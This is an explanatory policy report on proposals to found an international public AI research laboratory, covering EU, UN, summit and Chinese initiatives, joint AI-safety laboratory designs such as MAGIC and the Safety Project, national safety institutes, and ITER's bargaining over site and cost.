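In September 2026 Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a number theorist at the Université de Montréal, called on the EU and Canada to found an institution that would give scientists public frontier AI. That month von der Leyen was playing down the need for Europe to build frontier models, while Vestager's group was asking governments for much more computing capacity. The EU also had not yet settled its budget for 2028 to 2034, so it was a good time to propose an expensive institution.

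Canada would be a plausible partner. Bengio works in Montreal and Hinton in Toronto, and Canadian institutions already take part in ELAI. The Centre for Future Generations listed Canada, Britain and Switzerland among the trusted countries outside the EU that could join its proposed laboratory from the start.

EFAI's legal form, the EDIC, is less convenient for a partnership with Canada because only EU member states can apply to create one. Canada could at most join a consortium that others had designed. A treaty like CERN's would let Canada take part as a founder, but would take longer to negotiate and ratify.

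EFAI does not yet offer what Koukoulopoulos asked for. Its founding governments are all European, and they have promised open research rather than a service for scientists. A mathematician in Montreal may be able to read EFAI's results and perhaps download its models, but would need a computer powerful enough to run them.

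## What has become of the idea at the United Nations and at AI summits?

The institution Koukoulopoulos wants would span two continents. Since 2023, politicians and UN advisers have also discussed a global AI research institution. By December 2026, governments and their partners had set up a scientific panel, a yearly conference, a network for sharing supercomputers, a grant-making foundation and a treaty organisation in Shanghai, but no global laboratory.

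### Sunak's three-part plan

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, visited Washington with what the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* called a three-part "grand plan". Britain would host an AI summit. Governments would create a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. And an international body would do AI research under CERN's auspices.

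Much of this came from people around Sunak. Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator* reports that an unnamed ally told the Financial Times the priority was "agreeing a joint approach and ensuring international alignment". Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who had advised the American company C3 AI, thought the CERN model offered a "very controlled environment" for developing the technology. When Marcus spoke in Geneva in 2017, he instead wanted thousands of scientists with one goal. The week before the visit, the Guardian reported that Sunak hoped to make Britain a hub for AI regulation, in an article archived by News Sniffer.

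Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, as eNCA's *Sunak announces first AI summit, pitching UK role from US* (2023) reported, and held it at Bletchley Park that November. Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test models, but neither the proposed watchdog nor the proposed research body was created.

A prime minister can call a summit on his own authority but needs other governments' money to set up an international laboratory. It is also uncertain how hard Sunak pushed for the research body, because the reports of it relied heavily on briefings.

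### A "distributed-CERN"

A week before the Bletchley summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. The United Nations chose them from over 2,000 nominations.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a network of centres, with at least one or two in each region. Researchers who lacked computing power could use the network to get time on existing machines, along with data and training. The body called this a "distributed-CERN" and wanted it to strengthen national centres, not to act "as a concentrator of hardware, talent and data". Like ELLIS and the European Commission's scientific advisers, it argued that AI needs a more distributed approach than fundamental physics does.

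They also proposed a global fund for AI, which could pay for a minimum of shared computers for training small and medium-sized models, such as one that teaches farmers in their own language. They did not promise computing power that "even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire".

The advisers also had a political reason for restraint, having found that governments did not yet have "much appetite" for an expensive new organisation. They were discussing an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, but a laboratory would also be new and expensive.

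They allowed that if AI became so dangerous that governments needed enforceable limits, the agreement might include "formal CERN-like commitments for pooling resources". The precedent is the bargain behind the IAEA, in which countries share the benefits of nuclear energy in return for guarantees that nobody will turn it into weapons. Shared AI research would similarly be a reward for accepting limits. This gives advocates a new argument for a CERN for AI, but it makes the laboratory depend on an agreement that is much harder to reach.

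### How a text gets through a consensus negotiation

While the advisers worked, governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital policy. Two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, wrote a "zero draft" and revised it after hearing comments until no government objected. Heads of state adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, according to a timeline by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI.

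Consensus means that nobody formally objects, even if not everybody agrees. A delegation that dislikes a clause can ask for softer wording or more information instead of having to win a vote against it. The others have a reason to give way because they want to finish on time.

The global fund met this kind of resistance in spring 2024. According to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*, delegations were interested but asked what the fund would add and cost, and they generally preferred to strengthen existing bodies. In the adopted Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General only to suggest ways of financing AI training and infrastructure voluntarily. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* observes that the wording grew vaguer over successive revisions as negotiators sought broad agreement. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*,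 for instance, governments promise to strengthen partnerships so that developing countries get the money and skills to implement the Compact, but they don't name a sum.

A clause founding a laboratory would have been much harder to agree on. It would have to specify who pays, which country hosts the laboratory and who may use it, and a different group of governments could object to each answer. A scientific panel raises few of these problems. The advisers wanted its experts to work unpaid, with support from existing UN staff. A dialogue only requires governments to send someone to a meeting, and they can choose not to contribute to a voluntary fund.

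The UNESCO resolution of 1950 was vague and named no field of research, but Pierre Auger still used it to gather the consultants who planned CERN. The UN's AI texts have not yet given any official a similar mandate to plan a laboratory. The closest equivalent is the request for financing options, which Guterres answered with a report in July 2025. In it, he conceded that progress on the fund's aims "remains uneven and is not guaranteed", despite a year of financing announcements.

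Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes three ways to finance the fund. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of certain transactions, exchanges for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies could contribute, or development banks could share the cost. Raising $1 billion a year from the platforms alone would require them to pay the top rate on $2 trillion of transactions, and it is hard to see why they would volunteer.

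### The panel and the dialogue

The Compact also committed governments to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The advisers' final report came out that month, too late to have influenced these commitments, and the dialogue was already in the zero draft. The first revision renamed the dialogue a "contact group", according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*, but governments later went back to the original name. The advisers' interim report of December 2023 is a more plausible influence on the commitments.

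Governments then negotiated from January to August 2025 over how the two bodies would work. The main change in the fourth revision, on 17 July, concerned which diplomats would lead a later round of talks, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reported. The General Assembly approved the resolution in August, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology. Agreeing on a laboratory could easily take years, given that a panel and a conference took eight months.

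The table compares four of the advisory body's seven recommendations with what followed.

| Recommendation, September 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| An independent scientific panel | 40 experts, who published their first report in July 2026 |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | One meeting in Geneva in July 2026, with the next planned for New York in 2027 |
| A global fund for AI | Options for voluntary financing, July 2025 |
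| A small AI office in the UN Secretariat | An existing technology office with a wider remit |

According to the United Nations, the panel's experts come from every region and are independent of governments and companies. In their first report, they warned that safeguards could not keep up with the growth of AI, according to IISD (2026). They assess other people's research, much as the UN's climate panel does, and have no laboratory.

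The experts presented their findings at the first dialogue on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). A main theme was the gap between countries with and without AI infrastructure. The meeting ended with a summary by its two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, rather than an agreement among governments. Such a summary can record that many delegations want more computing power, but it doesn't oblige anyone to provide it. Maria Ressa, the Nobel laureate who co-chairs the panel, told UN News (2026) that the UN could organise a common response to AI, but asked whether its member states would act.

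### Switzerland shares its supercomputers

Small groups have moved faster. In January 2024, the Swiss foreign ministry and the university ETH Zurich launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) at the World Economic Forum in Davos. They said it would help reduce global inequality by making AI accessible to all, according to LUMI's *World’s most powerful supercomputers support UN SDGs and global sustainability* (2024).

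Greater Zurich Area lists ICAIN's other founders as EPFL (the technical university in Lausanne), the Swiss and Finnish national computing centres, Data Science Africa, and ELLIS. ELLIS had opposed CAIRNE's central hub for years, but ICAIN suited it because ICAIN had no central site. The ITU report notes that ICAIN, too, is described as a "CERN for AI".

ICAIN's main asset is access to computers that its founders already run. According to Swissinfo, it matches scientific projects in developing countries with supercomputers and AI experts. The ITU cites a partnership with AI Singapore, a national research programme, to adapt a Swiss language model for Southeast Asia. That is a modest result for a network nearly three years old, but it is practical cooperation between continents, which the UN's texts have so far only encouraged.

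Switzerland's national AI programme, the Swiss AI Initiative, uses a computer called Alps, which has over 10,000 AI chips. The programme planned to hand out 10 to 20 million GPU hours in 2026, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. That is a tenth to a fifth of what EFAI's member countries plan to provide each year. Researchers from outside Europe may apply, but every team needs a member at a Swiss institution. ICAIN connects the programme with the UN and other international organisations, so it can help a group in Nairobi find a Swiss partner, although the Swiss still decide who gets computing time.

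Switzerland has also changed how it presents the network. The launch statement stressed inequality, while the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* describes ICAIN as a strategic initiative for "trusted, sovereign and fit-for-purpose AI". The new description is closer to the sovereignty argument European governments make for their own laboratories. It could also appeal to poorer countries that don't want to depend on American or Chinese companies.

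### A foundation from the Paris summit

France started Current AI at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, where von der Leyen also launched InvestAI. Current AI is a non-profit partnership of governments, foundations and companies, including Google and Salesforce. It began with over $400 million in commitments and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to Granted AI, a website for grant seekers.

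Current AI calls its goal a "public option" for AI. It mostly funds other people's projects, so it resembles the UN's proposed fund more than a laboratory. Paris was ahead on funding, since its organisers had money on the day of the launch, while the UN was still listing possible donors five months later. But the $400 million is the amount backers promised, which is only a sixth of the target, and it doesn't measure what Current AI has built. Google's involvement also makes it harder to present the foundation as an alternative to the large technology companies.

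### What governments noted in New Delhi

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration does not provide for a shared laboratory or a pool of computing time, even though it has sections on "democratizing AI resources" and on science.

In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), governments "take note" of initiatives six times, a phrase diplomats use to mention something without endorsing it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. One of the initiatives is a charter to promote access to basic AI resources. Another, the International Network of AI for Science Institutions, is meant to "pool AI research capabilities across regions". That sounds like the advisers' distributed CERN, but the declaration gives it no budget,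 staff or machines.

CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that participants recognised the value of "shared AI research infrastructure". The declaration itself contains the weaker claim that making research infrastructure more available can help science, and does not say that countries should share it.

By the time the New Delhi summit began, diplomats had settled nearly all of this wording, and it was too late to add a laboratory. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from 10 February, is almost identical to the final text.

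The mild wording helped the declaration win endorsements from ninety countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. India did announce more computing power in New Delhi, adding 20,000 chips to the 38,000 it already had, but the chips belong to its national programme.

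### A treaty in Shanghai

China has shown that governments can still found an international AI organisation by treaty. It proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, calling it a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

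Ten of the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are African and twelve are Asian, and others include Russia, Brazil and Serbia (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). At least seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Togo and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026). CERN took about three and a half years to go from de Broglie's message to a signed convention, while WAICO took one year, partly because its negotiators did not have to satisfy the US government.

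The agreement's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping presenting it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", but mentions no laboratory or shared computers. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) links the organisation to China's ambition to lead in AI standards and infrastructure. China has the machines and companies to offer members substantial computing power if it chooses. Until it does, WAICO has the kind of treaty CAIRNE wants for Europe, but not the research that CAIRNE wants the treaty to support.

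### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 30 November he named the agreement the Manchester Compact and warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months".

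*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails": people must be able to control AI, developers must disclose risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve good purposes such as science and medicine. Burnham offers other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, but no research facility or computing time.

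Sunak's plan included a watchdog and a research body, while Burnham's has rules for governments to agree on and a national institute that can help them check compliance. Britain may have less need to propose an international body now that it has its own institute to offer. The Compact is still a proposal, and because the G20 also works by consensus, negotiations are more likely to weaken the text than to add an international laboratory.

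### Moving to another venue

Advocates who can't get a proposal through one venue can try another. In roughly six weeks of 2026, G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian in France, and the UN held its dialogue and then its AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). WAICO's founders met in Shanghai the week after. Each venue has different members, so a government that blocks a proposal in one may have no say in the next. A summit's host also writes the first draft and wants something to announce.

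Switzerland has used these opportunities best. It already had the computers and a few willing partners, so it could launch ICAIN in Davos without first persuading 193 governments. Eight months later, the UN's advisers named the network as a possible starting point for their distributed CERN. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* notes that Switzerland will also host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027.

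Changing venues has a drawback, since each host wants a project of its own. The New Delhi declaration names several Indian initiatives but not Current AI, which France had launched at the previous summit. A project that depends on one summit's host can lose its main sponsor when the summit ends. ICAIN and Current AI have partners and resources outside the summits, which gives them a better chance of lasting than an initiative that exists mainly in a declaration.

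### What poorer countries need

For many low-income countries, the choice between a central laboratory and a network matters less than whether their researchers can get computing power at all. The UN's advisers found in 2024 that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country, and that only one African country had any in the top 300. They cautioned that this was a rough measure because most of those clusters had few AI chips. At the New Delhi summit, Deepali Khanna of the Rockefeller Foundation said that the digital divide was turning into a "compute divide", according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*.

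The advisory body also had about 70 experts rate 13 obstacles to using AI in poorer countries on a scale from 1 to 5. Poor infrastructure scored 4.46, lack of compute 4.44, and the loss of trained people to other countries 4.37. The lack of international rules and standards came last with 3.71. These ratings come from experts, not the countries' governments, but they suggest that the UN and the summits have concentrated on what poorer countries need least.

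The figure for lost talent also suggests that a worldwide laboratory could harm poorer countries. If it were in Geneva or Shanghai and paid well, it would attract some of their few AI specialists. European advocates promise to keep talented people in Europe, and an African government could reasonably want the same for Africa.

The advisers also wrote that compute is "of no value" without skilled people and data, and that data centres need reliable electricity and internet connections. Poorer countries have had little chance to argue for any of this, since 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, had joined none of the seven main non-UN AI initiatives that the advisers examined. WAICO gives some of those countries a seat, which helps explain its appeal.

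The two aims are largely compatible. The advisers knew of a company in the Global South that had spent $70 million on three months of computing time to train one language model. Most developing countries cannot afford that, but they may be able to adapt a model that someone else has published, as AI Singapore is doing with the Swiss one. They would benefit from a public laboratory abroad if it published its models and they had enough computing power at home to run them.

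## How has the case for a joint AI safety laboratory been made and received?

Most advocates of a shared AI institution want to give scientists or countries more access to powerful AI. Since 2023 a smaller group, including researchers at the leading AI companies, has instead argued that governments should pool research on making advanced AI safe, because accidents or misuse could cause disasters across borders. Some also want countries to develop the most advanced AI only jointly. Governments have mostly responded by founding national institutes that test models and compare methods with one another.

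### From a public good to a joint project

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. It includes evaluations, which test what a model can do, and interpretability, which studies what happens inside it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls safety a public good, which people can benefit from whether or not they paid for it, and warns that it "may be underfunded by default". A company that develops a better test for dangerous behaviour bears the whole cost, but its competitors can use the test too. Chatham House gives auditing tools and datasets for finding harmful biases as other examples of work that companies might neglect.

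The argument for a joint laboratory is weaker for safety research that companies already pay for, such as work to stop their products from failing in front of customers. They have less reason to pay for research that mostly protects outsiders or might delay a profitable launch.

Public money alone would not be enough, because researchers also need frontier models to study and computers to run them on. Writing tests may only require sending a model questions, but interpretability research requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which companies guard closely. A university department has little to offer companies in return for the weights, but an institution backed by several governments might get them. Chatham House adds that researchers would need to see training data, and doubts that companies' voluntary promises of access mean much without a legal requirement.

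The remaining argument concerns competition between states. A government that expects a rival to build powerful AI first has a reason to skip precautions. If the two built it together, neither would gain by hurrying. But this requires a much bigger institution than the argument about underfunded research does, because the competitors would have to join one project or accept common limits. A laboratory that studies other developers' models need not slow anyone down.

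### A safety project or a monopoly

Ho and colleagues, who included Yoshua Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible institutions: an expert panel, a standards body, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and an AI Safety Project. They modelled the Safety Project on CERN and ITER, the international fusion reactor. It would recruit leading researchers, give them engineers and compute, and get models through agreements with AI companies. It would publish its safety findings but could license other inventions to its members. Ho and colleagues wanted a broad membership eventually, but expected the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project because people in other countries saw the risks differently.

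They made the argument about racing in support of the access partnership, not the Safety Project, and called it speculative. A neutral coalition with its own advanced AI might make falling behind less frightening, and governments might accept stricter rules in return for its technology. They left open whether a Safety Project would be the best way to make AI safer.

Chatham House said a joint AI safety laboratory would need its own computing infrastructure, staff to deal with companies and governments, secure funding, and privileged access to companies' models. It thought an intergovernmental status like CERN's would protect the laboratory from political pressure better than national status would. It also warned that technical research could address only some of AI's harms, because others appear only when people use a system in a particular setting.

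Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, wanted far more than a research laboratory. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce the monopoly in several steps:

- They would ban anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The paper suggests 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a fortieth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model the following year.
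- Cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, would block larger training runs.
- Members would keep a register of AI chips and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.
- MAGIC itself would try to build models that matched existing ones and were provably safe. It would then expand them slowly, and stop whenever it could not prove that they were safe.

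The computers would have no internet connection, and scientists who revealed secrets could go to prison. The proposal names Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. *Taking control* (2023) describes MAGIC in similar terms and pairs it with a global cap on compute.

MAGIC would deal with racing directly, but Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address whether a moratorium is politically feasible, which is the hardest part. They concede that the limit on computing power would have to fall as programmers learned to do more with less, and that one secretive site might make slower progress than many independent groups. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be less secure. MAGIC had from the start combined a joint laboratory with a ban on everyone else's work. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent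 AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

### Hassabis and the "final steps"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says he sometimes talks about "setting up an international CERN equivalent for AI". He wants a "rigorous scientific approach to the final steps to AGI", according to the blog New Savanna (2026). His wording suggests that companies could keep competing until AGI is close and then work together, a less drastic plan than MAGIC.

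Hassabis doubts that governments are ready to cooperate on AI. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules for AI had "to be international" but that countries seemed to be cooperating less. In April 2026 he still thought cooperation on safety would be "very hard with geopolitics as it is today" (Fortune, 2026). New Savanna includes the objection that support for a pause is "a pretty easy thing to say" when nobody expects competitors to agree to one.

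That July, Hassabis made a proposal that one government could carry out. According to Semafor, he wanted the United States to set up a standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the leading companies could coordinate a slowdown. He called this a starting point for international standards, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why China would follow an American body.

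### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

More recent proposals disagree about who should build advanced AI and when. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that CERN is the wrong model because people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. The research group prefers Intelsat, an organization that countries founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite network.

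Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this idea into a draft treaty. The United States and a small group of allies would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and would stop others from training frontier models. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Decisions to release a model's weights or change its basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Each founding government could shut down the data centres, so that the United States could not simply take over the project. The monopoly is meant to give the developers time to pause, since even a few months could be valuable at a critical moment. Forethought calls its support tentative and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

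*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours an American-led partnership of allies. It argues that the partnership would be more legitimate but less secure than a national project, and more secure than a company.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with AI talent but too little computing power, build frontier models together, without the United States or China. Its 29 authors include Bengio, who also signed the Bologna manifesto, and Holger Hoos of CAIRNE. Their main argument is sovereignty. Responsible development is both a goal of the partnership and a way to attract researchers who distrust the companies. Trustworthy AI is likewise both a goal and a selling point in the Centre for Future Generations' design.

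This partnership would start far behind the United States in computing power. By the blueprint's figures, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, and the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. The blueprint also projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though it says such estimates are unreliable. If the partnership did catch up, it would add a competitor to the race. Abecassis and colleagues reply that it could push others towards responsible practices by competing for the same scarce researchers. That might work, but only if the partnership is good enough to attract them.

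Other writers would rather slow AI down than build it jointly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, with each checking that the other complies. In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described how the two governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence calls it an arms control deal under which the two countries would regulate AI development jointly. The plan would also spread power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so it is close to the opposite of MAGIC's monopoly.

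*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a global project as a way to resume development cautiously after a halt, while everyone else remains under restrictions. It warns that this would take a "perhaps unprecedented level" of coordination, and that the project could become very powerful compared with any single member. If the halt could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could also prolong the halt by staying out.

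| Proposal | Who would build frontier AI | How it is meant to improve safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' Safety Project, 2023 | Companies, as now | Researchers study the companies' models |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Only the consortium | Development waits for proof of safety |
| Bridge powers' partnership, 2025 | The partnership, in competition with others | Its example and its appeal to researchers |
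| Forethought's project, 2026 | Companies hired by an American-led group | A monopoly leaves time to pause |
| AI Futures Project's plan, 2026 | Several companies and countries, under joint limits | Superintelligence arrives ten years later |

### Could the laboratory make things worse?

A laboratory that finds safer ways to build AI may also find ways to make it more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same performance from a smaller model, which could make the largest models much more powerful if applied to them. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with member countries, but any research it withheld would no longer be much of a public good.

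Forethought openly accepts that its project would speed up AI development somewhat. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, hoping to get far enough ahead to slow down later. The plan depends on the project's leaders being willing to stop just when they are close to success.

Leaks are another danger, because anyone with enough access to a model might copy it or learn how to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues reply that the laboratory could restrict access according to the task. Researchers can write tests without seeing a model's weights, and can do much interpretability work on older models that companies guard less closely. This is a good answer for research that can start now, though older models may lack the abilities that worry people most.

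Besides persuading the companies, a laboratory with foreign staff would probably need the US government's consent to study the best American models. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, according to Fortune (2026).

The laboratory would also compete with companies for scarce safety researchers. Ho and colleagues and Chatham House point out that these researchers may do their best work next to the engineers who build frontier models, and that a company without them would be less likely to notice problems. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts in both places. That would keep them close to the models but give companies more influence over a laboratory that already depends on them for access to those models. Chatham House worries about such influence and recommends CERN's council, where each country has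 one vote, as a safeguard. The council's rules prevent one country from dominating CERN, but they would not help much against a company that could withhold its models.

### Can it work without the United States and China?

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and Chatham House thinks it is arguably harder to found an international body now than it was after the Second World War. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) offers a more hopeful precedent from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union were still building weapons against each other but tested ways to use ground vibrations to check each other's compliance with a treaty on nuclear tests. It supports joint research on how to check compliance with an AI agreement, but it does not show that rivals would build the technology itself together.

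A laboratory that only does safety research could manage without China, since Chinese developers could read what it published, but a project meant to end the race would need China to take part. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared an international monopoly with two alternatives: preventing the spread of dangerous AI, and verifying that countries obey agreed rules. They concluded it was too soon to tell which of the three was most feasible.

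### How the proposals travel

These ideas have spread mainly among experts. Ho and colleagues discussed early versions of their paper at seminars in September 2022 and June 2023, then published it in July 2023. Miles Brundage, one of those colleagues, later promoted his own "CERN for AI". Bengio, another, also helped write the bridge powers' blueprint, which the Paris Peace Forum says came out of research institutes including Mila in Montreal and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The overlap helps advocates refine their plans, but it also means that fewer people independently support them than a long list of papers suggests.

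Advocates reach politicians partly through the press. The AI Futures Project gave its 2026 plan to Axios first, and Axios reports that US Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. This outreach has not led to a joint laboratory or an arms control deal.

Researchers at AI companies have also made requests by open letter. In July 2026 they asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI research, Fortune reported. They requested joint research, but not a laboratory. Company leaders have concentrated on limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want companies to agree how capable superintelligence may become, with new safeguards before each increase in capability. A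 day later, Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic also wanted limits.

### National institutes as a cheaper alternative

In 2023 Ho and colleagues thought Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce might grow into a multilateral research effort, but it became the national AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, had argued for an international institution where researchers could work in a controlled environment without a profit motive, according to Chatham House. A government can fund and host a national institute itself, without having to agree with other countries on a treaty or a site.

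Ten members formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In one joint exercise, institutes checked how well models followed safety rules in different languages (Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)). In another, they tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information (Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). The EU's AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025)).

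The network has since narrowed its stated purpose. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Two months later the American standards agency, NIST (2026), wrote that its AI centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

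UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members had just completed their first guide to best practice when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide explains to outside evaluators how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep records. The members planned to work on agents next. France's institute also published advice on what to test first when time, computing power and access are short. The network helps its members cope with these shortages, which a joint laboratory is supposed to relieve.

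The guide is a public good of the kind Ho and colleagues had in mind, and it cost much less than a laboratory. But the network's joint work measures models built by companies, while the Safety Project would also look for ways to build safer ones. The UN's scientific panel does not fill that gap, and EFAI's four reported early priorities do not include safety.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that they also want UN members to consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI passes agreed thresholds. She does not report a demand for a joint laboratory. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The signatories could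 set standards without them, but could not check compliance in the United States and China, where most of the leading companies work.

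## Who pays, who hosts and who may join?

Once several governments want a joint laboratory, they have to bargain over its cost, site and membership. The founders of ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, bargained over all three between 2001 and 2006 and kept detailed records. Their project was larger and slower than any AI laboratory now planned, but AI laboratories face two of the same problems, competition between sites and members who prefer to contribute in kind rather than in cash.

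### Cadarache against Rokkasho

ITER is meant to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei, as the sun does, can release more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. European, Japanese, Russian and American scientists had been preparing it since 1988. When governments began to negotiate, the possible sites were one in Canada, one in Japan and two in Europe.

The Europeans first chose their own candidate site. In November 2003 their research ministers voted unanimously for Cadarache, near Aix-en-Provence, over a site in Spain. As compensation, Spain got the agency that manages Europe's contributions, according to ITER's *28 June 2005*. Canada left the negotiations in December.

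That left Cadarache, in France, and Rokkasho, in northern Japan. *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (Physics Today, 2005) reported that China and Russia supported Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States backed Rokkasho. The deadlock lasted a year and a half.

Europe and Japan broke the deadlock by changing the order of the negotiations. In May 2005 they agreed on what the host would pay and what the other side would receive, before deciding which of them would host. This made losing much easier to accept, and on 28 June Japan withdrew its site. The project's team leader, Yasuo Shimomura, said Japan feared that more delay would damage fusion research.

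Japan got a good price. European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) and Max Planck Institute of Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device* (2005) give the main terms:

- Japanese companies would get 20 per cent of the construction orders, although Japan would pay only 10 per cent of the cost.
- Japan could supply 20 per cent of the scientific staff.
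- Europe would support a Japanese candidate for director-general.
- Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into related research projects in Japan.

The extra orders were worth about €460 million, based on the €4.6 billion estimate at the time. Europe would have had to buy those parts from someone, so it gave up work for its own industry rather than the full sum. Times Higher Education's *Lengthy ITER dispute concludes in favour of France* adds that Japan might also host some of the headquarters' functions.

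Negotiators have more to trade when the project is an AI laboratory, because its computers, researchers and registered office can be in three different countries. The governments behind EFAI could do as Europe and Japan did and agree on the compensation before they choose the sites.

### Three ways to divide €1 billion

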